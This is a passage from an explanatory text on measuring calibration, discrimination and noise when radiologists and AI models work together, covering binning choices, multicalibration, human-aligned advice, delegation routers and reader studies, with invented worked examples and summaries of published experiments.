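This uninformative reader would get a Brier score of 0.160, the same as the unaided reader in the example. Saying 84% on every scan with the display would score 0.134, slightly better than the 0.137 the reader achieved with two levels of confidence. In both conditions, overconfidence raised the reader's Brier score by at least as much as distinguishing surer from less sure diagnoses lowered it. Comparing the Brier score with uncertainty quickly detects this problem. Reporting AUC next to calibration error keeps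 a set of identical ratings from being mistaken for a success.

Even two perfectly calibrated sources with the same resolution can differ in usefulness. Hegeman and colleagues compare two such sources. The first gives a probability of 50% in two-thirds of cases and 0% or 100% in the rest. The second gives about 21% or 79%, equally often. If a doctor treats every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 25%, the first source is more valuable because it rules out disease in some patients with certainty. If the threshold is 50%, the second is more valuable because its probabilities are always well above or below the threshold. A team that knows the probability at which it will act should therefore check the quality of its decisions at that threshold.

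### How the grouping changes the answer

People who can state any percentage rarely use the same one often enough to analyse it separately, so researchers combine nearby values into bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel each other out. Suppose the unaided reader had said 95% instead of 90% and 65% instead of 80%, with the same accuracy. The reader would be 10 points overconfident on half the scans and 10 points underconfident on the other half. A single bin would show 80% average confidence, 80% accuracy and no calibration error.

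Li and colleagues sorted confidence ratings into four bins and Hegeman and colleagues used five, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable. People also favour multiples of 5 and 10, which often fall exactly on the boundary between two bins. Hegeman and colleagues calculated their measures twice, first with such answers in the lower bin and then in the upper bin, and averaged the results.

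Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, shows how the choice of measure can affect a conclusion. He tested whether well-calibrated radiologists benefit more from AI, using data on 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. His main measure was the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and accuracy, which is equivalent to measuring calibration with a single bin. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra 0.49 percentage points of improvement with AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93), nearly as much as the average improvement of 0.52 points.

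With calibration error measured in ten bins instead, the estimate was 0.36 points (interval −0.24 to 0.97), so the association was no longer statistically significant. The ten-bin version also used the stated probability of disease instead of confidence in the chosen diagnosis, so the bins may not explain the whole change. The two estimates are compatible, but the evidence for an association looks weaker in the ten-bin version.

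One remedy is to report several groupings that the researchers chose in advance. Another is to fit a smooth curve to all the answers. Hegeman and colleagues use the formula

log-odds of the event = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Perfect calibration gives α = 1 and β = 0. If α is between 0 and 1, people's probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%, and a β other than zero means that they are generally too high or too low. The curve needs no bins and shows what kind of error people make, but it can miss errors that do not follow its shape.

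### Small samples and coarse scales

Calibration error cannot be negative, so chance alone tends to make the measured error larger than the true error. A perfectly calibrated reader who reports 80% confidence on each of 20 scans will get 16 right on average, but will often get 14 or 18. The measured calibration error will average about 7 points, although the true error is zero. With 1,000 scans, the average falls to about 1 point. Using more bins increases this bias because each bin contains fewer answers.

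Researchers can estimate how much error to expect from luck by simulating a perfectly calibrated person who states the same confidences. For the unaided reader, this is about 1.2 points, well below the 5 points in the example. Before averaging over the groups, researchers can also correct reliability by subtracting *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1) for each group of *n* answers, where *q* is the share that were right. The Brier score needs no such correction.

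Hegeman and colleagues note that it often takes 100 or more trials to estimate one person's miscalibration. Pooling several people's answers gives larger groups of answers, but one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence. Calculating the error for each person and then averaging avoids this, but increases the bias from small samples.

AUC has its own problem with short tests, because it is undefined for anyone who gets every answer right or every answer wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with a six-question final test, could calculate it for only 401 of 704 participants. The people left out include the best performers, so the average may not represent the whole group. Longer tests with a mix of easy and hard questions would leave out fewer people.

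Confidence scales with only a few options can create calibration errors too. If a scale offers only 80% and 90%, someone who is right 85% of the time can't state the correct figure. Labels such as low, medium and high aren't probabilities, so researchers can't compare them directly with accuracy. Li and Steyvers replaced each label with the person's accuracy at that level. The resulting ratings can be used to combine answers, but they are calibrated by construction, so they can't be used to measure how well calibrated the person was. A study of calibration should ask participants for percentages. If only labels are available, researchers can still calculate AUC, which requires only that the ratings be ordered.

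### Do people judge their own results worse with AI?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested this with 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024; published in a journal in 2026 as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*). Participants could chat freely with GPT-4o but had to send at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many problems they had solved.

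In the first study, 246 people using AI solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. The only comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Fernandes and colleagues also recruited a group without AI for the second study. They promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates.

| Second study | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
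| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Participants' own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People with AI solved 3.6 more problems than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 problems higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. Divided by the 20 problems, the difference is a calibration gain of less than half a percentage point. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was weak in both groups. Participants with AI gave an average confidence rating of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong.

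The study supports the conclusion that AI raised people's performance without making them any better at judging it. It doesn't show that AI makes people overconfident, because people without AI had the same self-assessment gap. The study is easy to misread on this point. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), for example, calls it the most direct experimental test available and contrasts the better performance with a self-assessment gap that persisted.

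Some features of the design make the comparison less exact. Exclusions, mostly for finishing too quickly, removed 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only five in the group with AI. Nobody could estimate more than 20, so the group with higher scores had less room to overestimate. The confidence slider also ran from "unsure" to "certain" instead of showing probabilities, so its ratings can be used to calculate an AUC but not a calibration error.

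The result also depends on how good the model is. GPT-4o solved about 68% of the problems by itself. If participants had copied the answers of a model that solved 19 of the 20 problems and still estimated that they had solved 17, they would have underestimated their scores.

People underestimate themselves on some tasks. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants underestimated their scores on the six-question final test by 0.9 questions in the condition without AI and 0.5 in the condition with AI only. Neither the gap between estimated and actual scores nor AUC differed significantly between the five conditions.

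Hegeman and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities can improve people's calibration after the AI is removed. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with the correct answers provided, then 100 more, seeing the AI's prediction after each one. They then took a test without feedback or AI.

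The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but the researchers varied how they displayed its output. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities that were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

| What participants saw | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Calibration gain (95% credible interval) |
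|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 20.6 points | 15.9 points | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.3) |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 20.8 points | 21.6 points | −0.7 (−2.4 to 1.0) |
| Category only | 21.4 points | 21.5 points | −0.1 (−1.8 to 1.5) |

Only the cautious probabilities helped, even though they described the AI's performance less accurately. Participants were far too certain at first. According to the fitted curve, when people in the group given cautious probabilities said there was a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, the true figure was about 68% before they saw the AI's output and 76% afterwards.

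Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, and no group's resolution improved clearly more than another's. Participants who saw the cautious probabilities apparently became less certain in general, without learning which cells they should be less certain about. The same display could therefore harm people who are already underconfident. The test took place in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement lasts.

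## Why calibrated members do not make a calibrated team

Suppose the model in the invented example gives every diagnosis 85% confidence. It gets 850 of the 1,000 scans right, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But suppose it is right on 470 (94%) of the 500 scans the reader is more confident about, and on 380 (76%) of the other 500. Its 85% confidence is then too low for the first group and too high for the second.

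### Calibration depends on the grouping

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of cases. A source is calibrated for a grouping if the probability it gives each answer equals the frequency of that answer within the group. The coarsest grouping puts all cases together, so a source that always states the overall frequency of each answer is calibrated. The finest puts every distinguishable case in its own group, so only exact probabilities are calibrated. Ordinary calibration error groups cases by stated confidence, which falls between these extremes. A source is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for several groupings at once.

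A reader and a model usually group cases differently. For example, the reader may group patients by medical history, while the model may group scans by fine texture. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that each member is calibrated for its own grouping and ask whether the team's output is still calibrated for both groupings.

### Combining one answer with the model's probabilities

Suppose the model gives each of 200 scans a 75% chance of disease. The human reader can tell which 100 come from a group where 90% of patients have the disease and which 100 come from a group where 60% do, but reports only a diagnosis. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that people give each answer with the probability they assign to it, so this reader answers "disease" on 90 scans in the first group and 60 in the second.

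Of these 150 scans, 81 + 36 = 117 show disease, so the best combined probability is 78%. That figure is right on average but wrong in both of the reader's groups, where the true frequencies are 90% and 60%, because the answer "disease" doesn't show which group a scan came from. The loss does not depend on the unrealistic assumption about how people answer. A reader who always named the likelier diagnosis would answer "disease" on all 200 scans, and the combined probability would be 75% for every scan.

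The combined probability stays calibrated within the model's groups because the combination rule uses all of the model's probabilities. It is already the frequency of disease given those probabilities and the person's answer, so knowing the model's group for a scan would not change it. In a simulation with four groups for each member, the best possible combination had no calibration error within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 9.0 percentage points when the two members' information overlapped and 14.4 when it was separate.

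Collecting several independent answers from the person would gradually recover the lost information. A single stated probability would recover it immediately if it were well calibrated, but the probabilities people state often are not. The remaining option is to multicalibrate the model, so that its probabilities are also correct within the person's groups.

A different problem affects the published rule that multiplies the model's probabilities by the person's past reply rates, because it assumes that the two members' answers are unrelated once the true answer is known. Suppose a scan supports an 80% chance of disease and the model gives exactly that figure. The reader sees the same scan, always names the likelier diagnosis, and is right on 80% of diseased and 80% of healthy scans. When the reader answers "disease", the rule gives

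0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

The correct figure is still 80%, because the reader's answer adds no information the model had not already used. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this double counting occurs whenever the model's probabilities are exact and the person's answers are informative but based on the same evidence. They therefore expected better model calibration to help the team only when the person and the model used different information.

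They tested this on the distorted photographs from 2022, combining a network's probabilities with one human label per image, drawn at random from about six. They made the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing which answer ranked highest. The best-calibrated version of the network never produced the best combined predictions, as measured by accuracy, calibration error or log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A second set of human image labels showed a similar trend.

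People and networks were given the same photographs in these tests, so the researchers used simulated experts to study teams whose members have different information. The task was to classify skin lesions, and the model received only the images. When the expert had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model produced the best team. When the expert duplicated the model, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest team accuracy.

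The human labels therefore support the warning about double counting. A proof and a small simulation support the claim that the person's own calibration is lost, but this claim can't be tested on the labels because nobody knows which groups the people in the photograph study had in mind.

### Delegation moves the problem to the router

Delegation avoids these losses because only one member answers each case, but the router must identify the cases where the person is more likely to be right than the model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated router makes the best choices only if none of its groups mixes cases that should go to the person with cases that should go to the model.

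The router has only one estimate of the person's accuracy for each group, so it treats every case in the group alike. Suppose a group contains 100 scans and the model has an 80% chance of being right on each. The person is right on 57 of the first 60 scans (95%) and 18 of the other 40 (45%), or 75% overall. The router correctly estimates 75% and sends all 100 scans to the model, which gets 80 right. Sending the first 60 to the person instead would have raised the total to 89.

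More training data can help the router split the group if the difference is visible in the scans, but not if it depends on a medical history that only the reader knows. The loss disappears only if, for any given scan, the hidden information never changes which member is more likely to be right. This is a problem because such information is the main reason to delegate to a person.

Even without hidden information, a router needs to sort cases into finer groups as the person's expertise becomes more specialized. Eventually the router may contain so much of what the person knows that the person is no longer needed.

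Nalisnick and colleagues did not test the delegation results in an experiment. The small gains from routing that Shi and colleagues found are compatible with those results, but their study did not isolate hidden information as the cause. It may help to give the router the model's probabilities as well as the case. Combination may be better than delegation when the person knows much that the system does not, because the person's answer brings some of that knowledge into the result.

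### When calibrated advice misleads

When a model gives advice, the person combines its confidence with their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied yes-or-no decisions in which the person has some confidence before seeing the model's. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to say yes when either confidence rises, and prove that in some situations no such person can make the best decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

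The invented table below shows how this can happen. Each cell covers 100 scans and gives the share that show disease.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader gives 45% | 10% | 80% |
| Reader gives 55% | 70% | 40% |

Both members are perfectly calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60% and the rows average 45% and 55%. But when both lean towards disease, only 40% of the scans show it. This could happen if an artefact that resembles a tumour misleads both of them.

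The best policy is to diagnose disease only when exactly one member leans that way, which gives 300 right answers out of 400. A rational reader who diagnoses disease when one member leans towards it will also do so when both do. Such a reader can get at most 280 right. That still beats the reader alone (220) and the model alone (240), so the contradictory cell reduces the gain from teamwork but does not eliminate it.

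Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. A model is aligned with a person if the frequency of "yes" cases never falls when either the model's or the person's confidence rises and the other's rises or stays the same. If alignment is perfect, some rational policy is the best policy. If it is imperfect, the possible loss is proportional to the largest violation of alignment.

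Multicalibration can produce alignment by recalibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the model would then display 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%. The person must therefore state their confidence before seeing the advice. Because the displayed figure depends on that confidence, the software does much of the work of combining the two judgements that the person would otherwise do.

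The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from 471 people and four tasks. The AUC columns show how well each source's confidence separated "yes" cases from "no" cases, where 100% means perfect separation.

| Task | Largest alignment violation | AUC, AI alone | AUC, person alone | AUC, person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Art | 5.8 points | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
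| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 29.8 points | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People with AI outperformed the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, and by just 0.3 points. Among the other three tasks, people came closest to matching the AI on the worst-aligned one, which does not fit the expected order. The AI for the Cities task also had the lowest calibration error. Four tasks are too few to separate the effect of alignment from other differences between the tasks, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution.

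### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. After seeing a calibrated AI probability, they could change their guess.

To create misalignment, the researchers showed one group too few red cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's figure suggested, and too many when it held fewer. The largest alignment violation in this group was 20 points, compared with 6 and 10 points in two others. Yet the AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the misaligned group, at 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 and 9.0 in the other two.

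When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. In some games, though, the AI's figure led them away from a good first guess.

The theory explains little of this difference. The best result a rational player could have achieved was almost the same in every group, so the groups must have differed mainly in how participants used the advice. Because the researchers changed alignment by changing the cards people saw, misleading cards could also have affected decisions in other ways.

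A fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figure using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation fell from 20 to 12 points, and participants made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. Changing only the AI's figure helped, but far less than one might infer from comparing the original groups.

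Alignment may also make good policies easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) prove that a learner can find the best policy more efficiently when alignment is perfect. On data from two human studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still lose less while learning than one that made no such assumption, as long as a weaker form of alignment held.

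### No fixed rule is safe for every pair

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on rules that combine two members' calibrated probabilities. Any rule that never does worse than the less accurate member must essentially always follow the same member. This guarantee is much weaker than the one a designer might hope for, which is never doing worse than either member.

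The theorem applies to decisions with two options, scored by accuracy. It assumes that each member states perfectly calibrated probabilities and that the rule is deterministic and uses only those probabilities. The guarantee must hold for every possible set of cases. The rule may depart from its chosen member only when another member is completely certain, or in a fixed way when the chosen member says exactly 50%.

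An invented set of 100 scans shows why. The table describes half of them.

| Scans | True state | Reader's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Healthy | 40% | 62.5% |
| 10 | Disease | 40% | 100% |
| 25 | Disease | 100% | 62.5% |

The other 50 scans follow the same pattern with the reader's and model's figures swapped. Both members are calibrated. For example, the reader gives 25 scans in the table a 40% chance of disease, and 10 of them show disease. Each member gets 75 of the 100 scans right.

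A rule that follows the more confident member gets only 70 scans right. It wrongly chooses disease for the 15 healthy scans in the table because the model's 62.5% for disease exceeds the reader's 60% for health. The same error occurs on the 15 healthy scans in the other half. Averaging the two probabilities leads to the same decisions.

If a rule does not always follow one member, then for each member there is a combination of probabilities at which the rule contradicts that member. In their proof, Peng and colleagues construct cases in which the rule is wrong at that combination, does worse than the member it contradicts, and does no better than any other member. Mixing these sets of cases, one for each member, produces a set on which the rule does worse than every member.

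A calibrated prediction of 95% is not safe to follow, because such predictions may be right far less often when the other member disagrees. Only predictions of 100% avoid this problem, since a calibrated source is always right when it gives them. One safe arrangement is therefore to let one member decide and let the other override only decisions it is certain are wrong. People and models are rarely calibrated at 100%, so this guarantee would be hard to use in practice.

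The theorem does not imply that combining judgements usually fails. A rule can succeed if the members' errors are independent, or if its designer has learned from past cases how the members' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Yáñez and colleagues used past cases this way in their regression, which added experts to language models. The theorem also depends on scoring by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the member with the larger error. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two options.

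### When a less accurate model is the better partner

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated language model that was wrong on 25% of questions and discriminated poorly between its correct and incorrect answers. Lowering its error rate to 5% by withholding uncertain answers meant discarding more than half of the correct ones.

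Li and Steyvers worked out when better discrimination can make up for lower accuracy. In their model, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong, measured in log-odds. The distance between the curves, *d*, is measured in standard deviations and determines the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The person is right with probability *c* on every case and follows the AI only when its answer is more likely to be right than their own. If the AI's accuracy is *θ*, the team's accuracy is

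*c*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

*r* = (log-odds of *c* − log-odds of *θ*) / *d* − *d*/2

Here Φ(*r*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *r*. The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they follow the AI and it is right. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong, so correlated errors would lower the result.

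In an experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common colour. After answering, they saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI assistants and could revise their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times. The table compares their results with the formula's prediction for a person who is right 55% of the time, which was the average accuracy without advice.

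| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Predicted team accuracy | Observed team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The group with the least accurate assistant did significantly better than three of the groups with more accurate assistants. Participants made good use of the AI's confidence, perhaps because they learned the correct answer after every trial. Most human–AI experiments do not provide this feedback.

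An AUC of 0.99 is far better than language models usually achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites an average of 0.79 for one confidence measure over 30 combinations of model and task. With an AUC of 0.79, the formula predicts that the 55%-accurate assistant would bring the team to about 66%, which the person could match by copying every answer from a 66%-accurate assistant. The experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but a large difference in accuracy will usually be hard to overcome.

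At the other extreme, a person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so the AI's discrimination makes no difference to the result.

### Who benefits most from AI help

A person also needs to know how reliable their own judgement is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people who know this gain more from AI. They asked 732 participants to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 participants to receive a calibrated AI estimate on half the photographs.

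Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and accuracy on photographs without AI. Under these conditions, participants were right 65.5% of the time, and nearly 80% were overconfident. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people with equal unaided accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 1.4 points (standard error 0.5), about 20% of the average benefit.

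Overconfident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests that they overrode it too often, while underconfident people lost more where it was wrong. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

The researchers assigned the AI at random but could not assign calibration, so something else about well-calibrated people may explain the difference. The result held after they controlled for reasoning test scores. Martin's later analysis of radiologists found a similar association, but the association was weaker with a finer measure of calibration.

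Caplin and colleagues also measured inequality in performance as the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They estimated that the AI reduced this gap by 34% and that perfect calibration would have increased the reduction to 61%. The 61% figure assumes that training people to be better calibrated would have the same effect as natural differences in calibration, which the experiment did not test.

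Good self-knowledge did not guarantee good teamwork, however. With AI, 68% of participants still did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

### What users can tell from a model's explanation

A language model's internal probabilities can be informative without helping the user, who normally sees only text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reached 301 participants. They read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

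The models' internal confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the standard explanations achieved only 0.59 to 0.60, and their calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

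The researchers also generated explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those trials, participants' calibration and discrimination improved. Selecting trials this way simulates a system that adjusts its wording to its confidence, but no participant used such a system throughout.

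Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. This is close to Li and Steyvers's limiting case, in which confidence has no value to a person who is only guessing. A specialist, or a user who could look up the answer, might have gained more. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the gap may differ in size for current systems in ordinary use.

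### What to measure in each workflow

Checking each member's calibration separately misses most of these problems, so a designer also needs to check calibration within groups of cases that reflect what the other member knows.

| Workflow | Where to check calibration | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model's displayed probability, at each level of the person's unaided confidence | Whether the frequency of "yes" cases rises with both members' confidence |
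| Combination | The combined probability, at each level of the person's confidence | Whether the members' answers are still related once the true answer is known |
| Delegation | The router's estimate of the person's accuracy, in each group it can distinguish | The person's accuracy on a random sample of cases the router sends to the model |

Without the random sample, the router's records would include the person's answers only for cases it sent to the person. They would not show where, in the other cases, the person could have corrected the model using information hidden from it.

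When a model advises a user, evaluators should measure the user's estimate of whether the model is right separately from the probability the model displays or uses internally. If the model's probability is informative but the user's estimate is not, the designer should improve how the system communicates that probability before trying to improve the probability itself.

These checks need a lot of data. In their 2023 analysis, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez divided people's confidence into three levels and the model's into eight, and ignored any of the 24 combinations with fewer than 30 judgements. Getting 30 judgements for every combination would take at least 720, and more in practice because some combinations are rare. The checks may also need repeating, because Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's. A model aligned with new users may therefore not stay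 aligned with them as they gain experience.

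## Variance between decisions, and errors shared across a group

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out a way to measure noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies this method to doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy.

### Splitting error into bias and noise

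When many people judge the same case, their error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, and the mean squared error is bias squared plus noise squared. If readers measure a 20-millimetre tumour at 23 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The equation also works for yes-or-no answers scored as 1 and 0. If 70% of readers find disease on a scan that shows it, the 30% error rate is the sum of 0.3² = 0.09 from bias and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from noise.

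Noise has two parts of its own:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from people's general tendencies, as when one doctor consistently outlines larger tumours than another. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times, perhaps because of fatigue or time pressure.

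In an invented example, three readers each measure four tumours. The table shows their errors in millimetres.

| | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Tumour 3 | Tumour 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | +6 | +2 | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| Reader B | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reader C | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The mean squared error of the 12 measurements is 6.3. The overall bias of +1 contributes 1.0, and the variance between readers of the same tumour averages 3.3. The remaining 2.0 comes from errors the readers share on particular tumours. On average, they overestimate tumour 1 by 3 millimetres and underestimate tumour 4 by 1 millimetre. The error equation holds for each tumour separately, but a study that reports one overall bias for many cases needs a third term for these shared errors. Neither correcting the overall bias nor averaging over more readers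 removes the shared errors.

### Estimating each part

To estimate how much noise other readers would show on other tumours, researchers work backwards from the table.

To calculate pattern noise, they subtract the reader's average and the tumour's average from each error, then add back the overall average. For reader A on tumour 1, this leaves 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 = +1. They square these remainders, add them up and divide the sum by (readers − 1) × (cases − 1), which here gives 8/6 = 1.33.

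For level noise, they calculate the variance of the readers' averages, dividing by one less than the number of readers. The averages of +3, +1 and −1 have a variance of 4. Part of this is pattern noise that did not cancel out over only four tumours, so they subtract 1.33/4 and get 3.67. Adding the pattern noise² of 1.33 gives a total noise² of 5.0. This is higher than the 3.3 above, which described only these three readers.

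To measure occasion noise, the researchers need readers to measure the same tumour twice. They take the difference between a reader's two measurements, square it, average the squares over all such pairs and halve the result, because both measurements contribute variation. If the squared differences average 2, occasion noise² is 1.0, and the other 0.33 of pattern noise² is stable. The researchers can repeat only some of the readings, provided these are typical of the rest and enough time passes that readers don't remember their first answers.

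None of these noise estimates requires the tumours' true sizes, because subtracting a tumour's true size from every reader's measurement doesn't change the differences between readers. An organisation can therefore run what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit even when nobody knows the right answers. For the same reason, the audit cannot detect bias or shared errors.

### What agreement indices measure

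Most reader studies report an index of agreement instead of these variances. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several readers who sort cases into categories. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of readers who give the same answer, averaged over cases. Expected agreement is calculated by squaring each answer's share of all readings and adding up the squares. Kappa combines the two with the same formula as error consistency. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, and weighted versions give partial credit when answers are close on an ordered scale.

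For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + noise²)

Some versions leave out level noise, as does Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order in which two readers rank the cases. If one reader always scores two points higher than the other, their tau can still be 1. The tau-b version allows for ties, and it equals phi when the answers are yes-or-no.

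Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. Suppose readers are right on 90% of diseased scans and 90% of healthy ones, and err independently. Any two agree on 82% of scans, however common the disease is.

| Scans showing disease | Pairs of readers who agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |

The ICC has a similar weakness. If noise² is 5, the ICC is 0.95 when the variance between tumours is 95, but only 0.50 when that variance is 5. One hospital may therefore have a lower ICC than another because its mix of patients is different, rather than because its readers are less consistent.

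### Three reader studies compared

In three recent studies, the same readers judged the same images with and without AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), American physicians looked for abnormalities. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), readers judged X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), readers graded prostate scans on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion.

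| | Fetal ultrasound | Fractures | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Cases | 750 images | 107 examinations | 100 patients |
| Time between unaided and aided readings | At least 28 days | 8 weeks | None |
| Index of agreement | Tau-b, averaged over pairs | Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
| Agreement, unaided and aided | 0.26, 0.72 | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.58, 0.57 |
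| Performance, unaided and aided | AUC 0.69, 0.91 | Accuracy 83.4%, 90.7% | AUC 0.86, 0.87 |

The AUC here measures how well readers' scores separate patients with and without the condition. The three agreement indices are on different scales, so only the change within each study is meaningful.

In the ultrasound study, agreement and accuracy rose together, which suggests that much of the variation that disappeared was error. With AI, readers detected 88.5% of abnormal findings, compared with 54.2% without it, and raised fewer false alarms. The abstract reports that agreement rose from 26% to 72%, but these figures are tau-b correlations, not percentages of images.

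However, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers followed it in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. If those cases are images, then about three-quarters of the readers' errors with AI were on images that the AI also got wrong, so their errors were largely shared. Morisset and colleagues do not report how the readers did on the same images without AI, so we cannot tell how many of these errors the AI caused.

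The display itself may also have made readers more consistent. The researchers did not tell readers which eight findings counted, but the AI's display showed a verdict on each relevant one. A plain checklist might have produced part of the gain. The paper's first listed affiliation is Sonio, which makes the software.

The fracture study is more surprising, because the AI was right on only 74.8% of examinations, less often than the average radiologist. Copying it would have lowered the radiologists' accuracy, but they mostly used it to withdraw false alarms. Out of 188 images without a fracture, the average radiologist wrongly marked 31.7 unaided and 13.6 with AI. But when Pauling and colleagues counted individual fractures, the average number missed rose from 41 unaided to 47 with AI, out of 206. The average radiologist withdrew about 16 correct marks where the AI showed no fracture.

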